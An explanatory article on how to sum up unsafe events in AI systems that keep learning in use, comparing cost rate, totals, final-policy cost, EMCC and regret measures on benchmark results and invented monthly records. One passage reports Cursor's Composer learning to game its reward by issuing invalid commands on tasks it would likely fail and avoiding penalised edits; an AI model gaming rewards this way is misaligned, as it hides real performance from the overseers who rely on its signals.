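# Measuring harm in AI systems that keep learning after deployment: averages, totals and regret

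## What changes when an AI system keeps learning after release?

Some AI systems keep changing while people use them. A chatbot may keep notes on its users and consult them months later, and a software company may retrain the model inside its coding tool several times a day on what programmers recently accepted or rejected. As a system's behaviour changes, how often it does something unsafe can change too. Summarising its safety in a single figure therefore requires a choice about how to combine unsafe events that are spread unevenly over time. The figure could be the average over the whole period, the total, the excess over some tolerated limit, or the worst month, and these measures can rank the same systems differently. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, and from online optimisation, the mathematics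 of making a series of decisions without knowing what comes next.

### Frozen systems and learning systems

Safety testing has mostly assumed that a product will not change after the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process for a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training sets the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its responses. The developer then stops changing the weights, testers examine the model, and users get that same model, so the test results still apply to it. Developers may use feedback from users to build a successor, but the successor has to pass its own tests before release.

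The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar distinction in 2019 for software that diagnoses or treats patients. Its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm may read the same scan differently in March and June. The AI devices the agency had cleared by 2019 were typically locked, and its rules, which required a new submission for a significant change, suited them. For algorithms that learn, the agency proposed that manufacturers say in advance what may change and how. It issued final guidance on such plans in 2025, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

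Language models need a looser definition of "frozen", because they choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, defines a frozen system as one whose behaviour does not adapt, so that a given input has the same probabilities of producing each possible output for every user and at every time. Such a system can still do harm. If one request in a thousand of some kind gets a dangerous answer at release, about one in a thousand will get one a year later.

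The mix of requests, however, can change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list four ways the world changes after release: a system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender reshapes its users' tastes; conditions shift for outside reasons, such as seasons or worn parts; the people in charge revise the goals; and situations arise that the training never covered. They conclude that fixed systems are no safer than learning ones, since a fixed system either decays or needs people to step in. It is hard to dispute that a fixed system's rate of harm can rise. But the results they report from two live cases do not settle whether a learning system would do less harm, because they measure performance rather than harm. Lyft's method of matching drivers with riders brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue, and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab made 21%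 fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

### Where a system keeps what it learns

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning after release, according to where the system stores what it has learned. They call one exchange with the system a "turn" and a series of turns that share a context window a "session". A context window is the text that a model can take into account at once.

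In-context learning, which ordinary chatbots already do, happens within a session. Each reply depends on what came before it, so a question may get a different answer at the fiftieth turn than it would have at the first. The effect disappears when the session ends.

In storage-based learning, the model's weights stay fixed, but the system saves information in a store outside the model and retrieves it in later sessions. Examples include chatbot memory and agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) that edit their own instruction files. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) advertises an "Active Memory" that carries what matters to a user from one conversation to the next. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that pairs a fixed model with such a store and learns from everyday signs of success, such as whether a customer accepted the proposed solution.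 The researchers tested learning on banking tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. The standard procedure carries nothing over between attempts, which rules out learning from one to the next, so they started with an empty memory and let it persist across the four attempts at each task.

Parameter-based learning changes the model's weights. It is less common because, according to *Learning on the Job*, the computing equipment is expensive, new lessons can erase old ones, and every update requires a new safety evaluation. Most providers release a new model every few months, but Cursor releases new versions of its Cursor Tab tool throughout the day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar cycle for Composer, the company's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, converts users' reactions into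 rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours.

This process twice taught Composer behavior its developers did not want. They had been discarding cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so these commands carried no penalty, and the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and corrected the reward. Neither change harmed anyone, but both arose from ordinary use.

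Composer is a borderline case in the classification. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider and one-off retraining at a user's request, because neither is continuous and autonomous. The first exclusion is hard to apply when a new version is released every five hours. Each version is frozen and has passed its tests, but someone who uses the tool for a month could use more than 140 of them.

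Sources also disagree about what counts as "continual learning". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights, arguing that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference matters a great deal for repair. It matters less for counting harm, because a bad entry in an agent's memory can raise its rate of unsafe actions just as a bad weight update can, so a broader definition that includes changes to memory is better for that purpose.

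### The release test as the first point of a path

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system as having an internal state, which may include its memories, the conversation so far and its weights. Its output depends on both the input and that state. Tests on the released version of a frozen system still apply later because its state never changes. Each exchange can change a learning system's state, so its tests cover only the state in which all copies start. The copies then diverge because they meet different users and tasks. Their outputs also influence what users ask next, so a small early difference can grow.

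CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant described by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, shows how a system's refusals could weaken without any attacker. On release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software. Some users object, most of them for honest reasons, such as testing their own company's defences. If CodeBot updates itself on whatever leaves users satisfied, it would refuse a little less often each week. After six months, the original test of its refusals would no longer describe how it behaves.

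CodeBot is a thought experiment, but Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work in which language models lose some of their safeguards during one long conversation. The evidence so far is firmest for this lowest level of change. They consider the same decline plausible when stores or weights change, by analogy with the side effects of one-off retraining. They judge it infeasible to retest a system after every change if it changes often and separately for each user, so they propose evaluating whole paths of behaviour instead.

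### Steps, costs and limits

Most of the terms for describing harm along such a path come from reinforcement learning. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced a set of simulated worlds in which a robot has to, for instance, reach a goal without driving through hazardous patches of floor. Each movement of the robot is a step, the smallest unit for counting harm. An episode is a bounded run of steps, after which the simulator rearranges the objects and the robot starts again. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from its sensor readings, and learning means changing the policy.

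At each step, the simulator records a reward, which measures progress towards the goal, and a separate cost, which is normally 1 if the robot did something unsafe and 0 if it did not. The designers also set a limit on the cost they will tolerate per episode. Ray and colleagues prefer this to a single score with a penalty for accidents, because nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will make the robot as safe as they want. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and with one that is too large the robot may learn nothing.

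A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, combines these parts into one problem. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, whatever came before.) With r for reward, c for cost, T for the last step of the episode and d for the limit, the task is to find the policy that

maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode might go.

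Suppose that the robot can take a short route through a hazard, with 8 unsafe steps and a reward of 10, or a detour with no unsafe steps and a reward of 6. The limit is an average of 2 unsafe steps per episode. The best policy under this rule takes the short route in a quarter of episodes, chosen at random, and the detour in the rest. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 8 × ¼ = 2, exactly the limit, and its expected reward is 10 × ¼ + 6 × ¾ = 7. But about one episode in four contains 8 unsafe steps, four times what the designers said they would tolerate. Because the limit applies to an average, even this basic model already assumes one way of adding up harm.

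The constraint in a CMDP classifies each policy as acceptable or unacceptable, but a learning system goes through a long series of policies, some above the limit and some below. The CMDP has no rule for combining their costs. Ray and colleagues surveyed the field and found no agreed rule. Some researchers compared graphs of cost over time by eye and preferred the methods with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted every entry into an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate, the average cost per step over the whole run.

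For a language-model agent, a step can be one interaction and an episode one task. This mapping is only approximate, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that CMDPs carry over cleanly to general-purpose models. A simulator can be reset after each episode, but the effects of giving a customer bad advice can last after the task ends. Counting harm doesn't require the full model, though, only a log of interactions with each one labelled safe or unsafe.

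### When "training" is also deployment

Papers on reinforcement learning usually call the period in which the policy changes "training", and assume that deployment comes after it. This is harmless while the learning takes place in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody. Ray and colleagues expected learning to move out of simulators, because interactions with people are hard to simulate and developers would want their systems to learn from real ones. Jackson and colleagues give the same reason for training Composer on live use, noting that a computer is much easier to simulate than a programmer. Behdin and colleagues write that in systems like this "the deployed model is the learning system, and production data is training data".

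When a system learns among its users, "cost during training" is the harm those users suffer, rather than just a stage of development as it is in a simulator. This is why Ray and colleagues want any measure of safety to cover all of a system's actual experience, including its early mistakes, and object to measures that draw only on separate test runs. Their own experiments used simulated costs, so the results help compare learning methods but are little evidence of how often a real product would hurt someone.

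### Four records with the same total

An invented example illustrates the choice of measure. Four systems each handle 1,000 interactions a month for ten months, and their overseers tolerate up to 10 unsafe events in any month. Each interaction is one step, and each unsafe event counts as one unit of harm.

| Unsafe events in month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
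| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Early harm | 55 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Oscillating | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Drifting | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 100 |

A frozen system in a stable world would produce something like the steady record, although the monthly counts would vary around 10 by chance. The record with early harm is consistent with a system that harms users through its mistakes and learns from them. The oscillating record could come from a system that becomes less cautious after every month without harm and more cautious after every month with harm. CodeBot's record would drift, but so might that of a frozen system whose users began to ask for riskier things, so the record alone is not enough to identify the cause.

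A release test that matched the conditions of the first month would rank the drifting system best, with 1 unsafe event in 1,000 interactions, and the early-harm system worst, with 55. In month nine, the oscillating system would rank worst, with 20. In month ten, the oscillating and early-harm systems would tie for best, with zero, and the drifting system would rank worst, with 19. The ranking depends on the month tested, even though each of the four systems caused 100 unsafe events in 10,000 interactions over the ten months.

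## What does the average over a whole run show, and what does it hide?

Each of the four example systems did something unsafe in 1% of its interactions. This average over a whole run is the cost rate, one of three simple figures for summarising a log of unsafe events. With cᵢ for the cost of step i and N for the number of steps in the run:

total cost: C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

cost rate: ρ = C ÷ N

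The third figure, final-policy cost, is the expected cost per episode of the policy the system has when learning ends. Researchers estimate it by switching learning off and running that policy through test episodes. A deployed system that never stops learning has no final policy, so the nearest equivalent is the cost of its latest month. In the example, this is 10 for the steady system, 0 for the early-harm and oscillating systems, and 19 for the drifting one. Unlike the total and the cost rate, which include every step of the run, final-policy cost can leave out everything that happened during learning.

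### The case for the cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommended the cost rate as a measure of "safety regret". Regret is the gap between what a system did and some standard. The implied standard is a system that never does anything unsafe, so all cost counts towards the gap. They called the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defended it against two alternatives, total cost and sums that count only the cost above the limit.

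They objected that totals are hard to compare between runs of unequal length. Suppose robot A takes 1,000 unsafe steps in a run of 100,000, and robot B takes 1,500 in a run of 200,000. Robot A has the lower total, but robot B is unsafe less often, in 0.75% of its steps compared with 1% for robot A. When two runs are equally long, the one with the lower cost rate also has fewer unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues objected to counting only the excess because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, wherever the limit lies. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, a robot that takes 24 and a robot that takes 2 both have an excess of zero, although the first was unsafe twelve times as often. This objection fits poorly with the same paper's argument for using limits at all, which is that once a system meets its safety requirement, lowering the cost further does not make it meaningfully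 safer. Which argument applies depends on the limit. A motor may withstand some overheating without damage, and below that amount less heat brings no benefit. But overseers who tolerate ten dangerous answers a month are accepting some harm, because each of the ten can still hurt someone. The cost rate suits limits of this sort better.

It can also be compared with the limit. If T is the average number of steps in an episode and d is the limit per episode, then the run met the limit on average when ρ × T ≤ d. In the example, each month counts as an episode, and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is exactly the limit. All four systems therefore met the limit on average, including the one that caused 55 unsafe events in its first month.

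### The 2019 results

Safety Gym, the set of simulated worlds that Ray and colleagues built, has 18 environments with hazards. They combine three robots (a simple Point robot, a Car and a four-legged Doggo), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The researchers trained each method three times in each environment from different random starting conditions. They set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode, a cost rate of 2.5%.

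Two of the methods, PPO and TRPO, are standard learning algorithms that ignore cost. Their "Lagrangian" versions subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and adjust the penalty depending on whether the robot is over or under the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty at every update to try to keep each new policy within the limit. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's results set to 1.

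| Method | Return (total reward per episode) | Final-policy cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

By the end of training, the Lagrangian methods had 2–3% of PPO's excess cost, but their cost rates over the whole run were about a quarter of PPO's. Excess cost (the middle column) includes only cost above the limit, while the cost rate (the last column) includes all cost, so a robot that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would score zero on the first and well above zero on the second. The difference between the columns therefore does not prove that the Lagrangian methods did most of their harm early.

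An agent can also have a low cost rate because it does very little. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian had 22% of PPO's cost rate and a return of zero, so it was safer but useless. This is one reason to report the return alongside any measure of harm.

In Ray and colleagues' rankings, an agent whose final policy broke the limit came below every agent whose final policy met it, however little harm it had done while learning. They used the cost rate only to compare agents that ended within the limit and had trained for the same number of steps.

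The scores for individual methods are now mainly of historical interest, because they depend on how each method was coded. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, compared its own version of CPO with an earlier public one. When the Point robot had to reach goals among hazards, the new version ended with a cost 1.10 times the limit, and the earlier one with 1.99 times.

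### Long runs dilute early harm

Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a much longer run could "average away" harm from early in training. Suppose the early-harm system runs for another 90 months at the same rate of use without a single unsafe event. Its cost rate falls from 1% (100 ÷ 10,000) to 0.1% (100 ÷ 100,000), but its total is still 100 because the later months don't undo the harm to people in the first two.

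The lower figure is still accurate, and it reflects what the system learned. A frozen system with a constant rate of 0.2% would have caused 200 unsafe events over the same 100 months, twice as many. Comparing 0.1% with 0.2% is fair for someone choosing a system to use for 100 months, but it is misleading for someone about to start using a new copy of the learning system, because the rate in the first month was 5.5%.

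Extra traffic has the same effect as extra time. If the operator of the early-harm system had also used it to answer 90,000 harmless unit-conversion requests during the original ten months, the cost rate would again have been 0.1%, but nobody would have been safer. A cost rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps and some description of what they involved. Readers can also multiply the rate by the number of steps to recover the total.

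### Swings disappear in the average

Ray and colleagues also conceded that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as one whose cost is constant. They considered the swinging run clearly worse because it is unstable. In the example, the steady system never exceeds the limit of 10 events a month, while the oscillating system reaches 20 in five months out of ten.

Whether this makes the oscillating system more harmful depends on how harms combine. If each unsafe event hurts one person by the same amount, the two systems did equal harm and should get the same score. The swings matter if events do more damage when they come close together, for example because staff can handle only ten a month. They also affect prediction, because the steady system will probably cause about ten events next month, but the forecast for the oscillating system could be 20 or 0, depending on where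 it is in its cycle.

Reporting how much of the run the system spent at different levels of cost can make swings visible. Ji and colleagues sorted training into bands from "Strongly Unsafe" to "Strongly Safe". PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training in the two extreme bands than CPO did, which is a sign of larger swings. A version of PPO-Lagrangian with a controller designed to damp the swings entered the "Strongly Unsafe" band less often. Such a breakdown would distinguish the steady record from the oscillating one. But it discards the order of events, so a system with five bad months followed by five clean ones would look the same as one that alternated between bad and clean months.

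### The final policy can differ from the rest of the run

Final-policy cost is a suitable measure for a system that stops learning before release, because users encounter only the final policy. If a system keeps learning while people use it, this measure can greatly overstate or understate the harm they experienced.

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared five safety methods on six simulated tasks, with five repeats of each. They recorded the percentage of unsafe steps both over the whole of training and in tests of the trained policy. In the Stabilization task, the system has to balance a pole on a cart without letting it swing too fast. In SpeedLimit, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a set speed.

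| Method | Stabilization: trained policy | Stabilization: whole run | SpeedLimit: trained policy | SpeedLimit: whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 0.00% | 1.77% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 0.02% | 2.07% | 1.07% | 1.85% |
| Lagrangian | 0.03% | 9.05% | 27.17% | 8.01% |
| Recovery RL | 0.10% | 16.63% | 15.10% | 8.25% |
| Safety Layer | 6.98% | 18.27% | 12.73% | 8.00% |

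In Stabilization, four of the methods ended within a tenth of a percentage point of one another, but during training Recovery RL took more than nine times as many unsafe steps per thousand as the Unrolling Safety Layer. The two would look almost equally safe in a table of final results.

SpeedLimit shows the opposite pattern. Three methods ended with a higher rate of unsafe steps than their average for the whole run, like the drifting system, whose rate is 1% overall and 1.9% in the last month. Here the cost rate made the methods look safer than they were at the end of the run. The size of the gap is uncertain for the Lagrangian method, whose final rate has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, but the gap is in the same direction for all three.

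Final-policy cost also depends on when the run stops, since an oscillating system may be at a high or a low point. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark with six tasks in the video game Doom, reduces this problem by averaging the last ten measurements of each run. In the example, averaging the last two months gives 10 for the steady system, 0 for the early-harm system, 10 for the oscillating system and 18 for the drifting system. The oscillating system's result no longer depends on the month in which the record stops, but the early-harm system still gets a perfect score.

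### Steps, episodes and tasks as denominators

Safety Gym's episodes all have 1,000 steps, so a cost per episode converts directly into a cost per step. The conversion fails in simulators that end the episode when the robot falls over. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, and a step is unsafe if the robot moves too fast. One hopping robot falls after 20 steps, 15 of them unsafe. Another stays upright for 1,000 steps, 100 of them unsafe. The first robot meets the limit and the second breaks it, even though 75% of the first robot's steps were unsafe and only 10% of the second's were.

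The robot that falls could not break this limit even if every step were unsafe, because it takes only 20 steps per episode. It also passes the test that Ray and colleagues derived from the cost rate, since 0.75 × 20 = 15. But over 1,000 steps, it would go through 50 episodes and take 750 unsafe steps.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, found this effect when comparing methods on a simulated hopping robot. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, so it looked safer on the graph of costs. But its episodes were much shorter, because the robot kept falling. Measuring cost per step would correct for this. Another remedy is to assign a cost to the fall itself, as Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) do in *CRAX*, in a task where a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazards.

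Harm per step can also mislead, because a slower system can spread the same harm over more steps. If two delivery robots each spend five steps per trip in a danger zone, but one takes 100 steps per trip and the other takes 200, their harm rates are 5% and 2.5%, even though they do the same harm per delivery. For a service that people use to get a job done, harm per completed job is often more useful.

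*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) keeps a running count of the training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal, and a separate count of those in which it does so without breaking any constraint. A robot that stands still scores zero on both, which avoids the Doggo problem. However, the count of safe successes does not reflect the severity of failures, because an episode that ends in a harmless timeout and one that ends in a serious collision both add zero. On its own, it also would not distinguish between the four example systems, because each would have 9,900 safe successes if every interaction achieved its purpose.

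### How long each violation lasts

Eckel and colleagues also objected more generally that the cost rate ignores whether unsafe steps come singly or in long stretches. They compared two paths through a forbidden zone with similar numbers of unsafe steps. The longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps was 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They argued that a long violation is more harmful than several brief ones, and that brief crossings teach the system more about where the boundary lies. Only the first argument is about harm, and it is plausible for a robot in a hot room, where damage builds up with time, but weaker for a robot that knocks over a vase each time it enters the zone.

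Their alternative measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. Learning methods collect experience in batches of one or more episodes. For an episode τ, let m(τ) be the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps and l(τ) the length of the episode. For a batch D:

MCC(D) = the largest value of m(τ) ÷ l(τ) among the episodes in D

EMCC = the average of MCC(D) over all batches

If a batch contains two episodes of 50 steps, with longest stretches of 8 and 3, its MCC is 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16.

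Eckel and colleagues made two refinements. They calculated EMCC separately for each third of training, so that a clean ending could not dilute a harmful beginning. And within each third they averaged only the worst tenth of the batches. This is an application of conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which for a quantity Z and a share α has the definition

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ VaR_α(Z)],

where VaR_α(Z), the value-at-risk, is the level that Z exceeds with probability α. In words, CVaR is the average of the worst cases. Suppose that 18 batches have an MCC of 0.2 and two others have 0.6 and 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.25, but the average of the worst tenth is 0.7.

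The researchers tested five methods, three times each, on four levels of a simple new task and on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In the new task, Circle2D, a point must get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. The table gives two of the comparisons they used to argue for EMCC.

| Task and method | Cost rate | EMCC in each third of training | Final-policy cost |
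|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, hardest level (limit 5): CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.28 |
| Circle2D, hardest level (limit 5): WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
| SafetyPointCircle (limit 25): TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 74.73 |
| SafetyPointCircle (limit 25): SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 182.4 |

In Circle2D, the three measures lead to different conclusions. CPO and WCSAC, a method that tries to control the worst outcomes as well as the average, tie on cost rate. CPO had shorter violations during training, as measured by EMCC, while WCSAC ended with a much safer policy. CPO's result on EMCC is more convincing because the definition of that measure put CPO at a disadvantage. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, and the largest of ten values will usually be higher than a single value.

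In SafetyPointCircle, the batches bias the result in the other direction. TRPO-Lagrangian's score for each batch is the maximum over 20 episodes, while SAC-Lagrangian's comes from a single episode, which may explain some of SAC-Lagrangian's apparent advantage. SAC-Lagrangian also took unsafe steps about twice as often, and its final policy had more than seven times the permitted cost. To call its learning safer, one would have to believe strongly that long violations are much worse than frequent ones.

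A system that repeats a short violation in every episode can also have a low EMCC. On three levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take a short route straight through the forbidden zone. The crossing took about 9 of the 50 steps in each episode, above the limit of 5, yet TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of any method in the last third of training. For this reason, Eckel and colleagues recommend checking EMCC against the graph of expected cost.

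Dividing by episode length also brings back a form of the denominator problem. A robot that falls after four steps, the last two of them unsafe, scores 0.5, while one with 400 consecutive unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode scores 0.4.

The four records don't include the order of events within each month, but we can do a similar calculation with months in place of steps. The table compares the longest run of months over the limit with the CVaR of the monthly count. With ten months and α = 0.1, CVaR is the count in the worst month.

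| Measure | Steady | Early harm | Oscillating | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of months over the limit | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsafe events in the worst month | 10 | 55 | 20 | 19 |

The longest run clearly identifies the drifting system, but it does not detect oscillation. The oscillating system scores 1, the same as a system that went over the limit only once, and it would still score 1 after ten years of swings. The worst month separates the oscillating system from the steady one, but it gives almost the same score to the oscillating and drifting systems, although only the drifting one is getting worse.

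Even without EMCC, splitting the run into parts shows when the costs occur. The drifting system's cost rate is 0.3% in months one to three, 0.9% in months four to six and 1.6% in the last four months. The early-harm system's rates for the same periods are 3.3%, 0% and 0%.

### What recent studies report

Only some later papers have followed Ray and colleagues' recommendation. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, reports the cost rate alongside the return and the cost per episode. The main tables in Safety-Gymnasium and *HASARD* report only the reward and cost at the end of training. CRAX, the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, does the same in its headline results, which come from 128 test episodes of each final policy. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) also uses separate test episodes, and reports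 the share that contain any violation.

An appendix to CRAX shows how much this can leave out. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues calculated the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training, counting periods below the limit as zero. A method called P3O had the best record in the main results, with the highest reward of any safe method in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. But it also had the largest average excess of the four in nearly every easy-level task where any of them broke the limit. In the task of making a humanoid robot run without going too fast, P3O's cost during training was on average more than double the limit. All four methods met the limit by the end of training on that task. Only FOCOPS had never exceeded it, and it had barely learned to run.

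Some papers that propose new learning methods measure more of the run. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) comes closest to the cost rate by reporting the average cost of all training episodes. It also reports the share of episodes that broke the limit and the average excess in those episodes. In the four records, the share of months over the limit is 0% for the steady system, 20% for the early-harm system, and 50% for both the oscillating and drifting systems.

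*CSPO* (2026) also reports how often a method breaks the limit during training and how long the method takes to get back below it, but it starts counting violations only after the first 30% of training. In the example, this would exclude the first three months. The drifting system would then be over the limit in five of the remaining seven months and the oscillating system in three. The early-harm system would have no violations, because all 100 of its unsafe events happened before the count began.

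## When do good stretches cancel bad ones?

The early-harm, oscillating and drifting systems each exceeded the limit of 10 unsafe events in some months, but all three met it on average. Calling this compliance means accepting that a month below the limit can make up for a month above it. Researchers who study learning under limits disagree on whether to allow this, and the formulas for the two choices can differ only in where a bracket is placed.

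### Regret and violation

Regret, the gap between a system's record and some standard, usually takes as its standard the best policy that keeps within the limit. The system has to find out which policy that is, so some regret is the price of learning. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied a system that goes through K episodes of a CMDP and may use a different policy in each. They measured reward and cost separately. Let Rₖ be the expected reward of the policy in episode k, R* the expected reward of the best permitted policy, Jₖ the expected cost in episode k and d the limit. Then, in terms of reward,

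regret = (R* − R₁) + (R* − R₂) + … + (R* − R_K)

signed violation = (J₁ − d) + (J₂ − d) + … + (J_K − d)

Both sums can contain negative terms. In the earlier robot example, with its limit of 2 unsafe steps per episode, the short route (8 unsafe steps) earns 10, the detour (none) earns 6 and the best permitted policy averages 7. Suppose a robot takes the short route once, then the detour three times, and repeats. Its regret over one cycle is −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, and its signed violation is 6 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 0. It matches the best permitted policy on both measures, even though it breaks the limit in every fourth episode.

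The −3 comes from the episode in which the robot broke the limit. A policy can earn more than the best permitted one only by exceeding the limit, so low regret can be a symptom of unsafe behaviour. Efroni and colleagues therefore also defined stronger versions of both measures, which count negative terms as zero. With [x]₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise,

positive-part violation = [J₁ − d]₊ + [J₂ − d]₊ + … + [J_K − d]₊

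and likewise for regret. The robot now has a violation of 6 and a regret of 3 in every cycle.

A bound on positive-part violation also bounds signed violation, because no term is larger than its positive part, but the reverse is not true. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a cost that alternates between ε above the limit and ε below it. After T rounds, the signed sum is at most ε, but the positive parts add up to εT ÷ 2. With ε = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the signed sum is at most 1 and the positive parts add up to 500. The difference between the two measures is always the unused allowance, which is the total amount by which costs fell below the limit.

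This distinction determined what Efroni and colleagues could prove. For two methods that solve a full planning problem before every episode, they showed that the positive-part measures grow no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors. For two methods that need less computation, based on the Lagrangian penalties that many practical systems use, they could bound only the signed sums. Later researchers found methods with stronger guarantees. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) presents a method whose positive-part violation hardly grows with the number of episodes, T, although its bound on regret is high, at T^(5/6).

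### The four records

The example systems have the following results when each month is one period and the limit is 10. The last row squares each month's excess before adding, a variant from online optimisation.

| Measure | Steady | Early harm | Oscillating | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Signed violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-part violation | 0 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
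| Squared violation | 0 | 3,250 | 500 | 165 |

The signed measure gives all four the same score because it equals the total cost minus the limit times the number of periods, which is 100 − 10 × 10 = 0 for each. For runs of equal length with the same limit, ranking by signed violation is therefore the same as ranking by total cost.

Positive-part violation separates the systems, but the steady one gets a perfect score of zero despite causing 100 unsafe events, because the measure leaves out events the overseers tolerated in advance. This omission led Ray and colleagues to count all harm. It also means that a generous limit improves every score. If the overseers had tolerated 20 events a month, the oscillating and drifting systems would have scored zero too.

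Of the three systems that broke the limit, the drifting system has the lowest violation after ten months, but it is the only one getting worse. Its violation is low because it stayed below the limit for the first half of its record. If its monthly count kept rising by two, its positive-part violation would reach 81 in month fourteen, the highest of the three. The early-harm system would still be at 80 if it had no further events, and the oscillating system would be at 70.

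Squaring makes the drifting system look even better over the first ten months. Its plain violation is about a third of the early-harm system's, and its squared violation is about a twentieth.

Tracking the signed sum month by month can show more than its final value does. The early-harm system's sum reaches 80 after two months and then falls by 10 a month. Efroni and colleagues' guarantees for the penalty methods hold at every point in the run, so they would limit such a peak. But the drifting system's sum is −25 after month five and still −9 after month nine, by which time the system has broken the limit four months in a row. The sum doesn't rise above zero until month eleven, because the early months below the limit offset the later months above it.

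Positive-part violation tends to come out too high when overseers calculate it from event counts, because the formula uses expected costs, which nobody observes directly. A frozen system that causes 10 unsafe events a month on average will have some months with 13 and others with 7. Clipping at zero counts the excess in the bad months without subtracting the shortfall in the good ones. Over ten months, chance alone would give such a system a positive-part violation of about 12 on average, half the drifting system's score, while its signed violation would average zero. When counts are small, a modest positive-part violation is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong.

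### Long-term constraints

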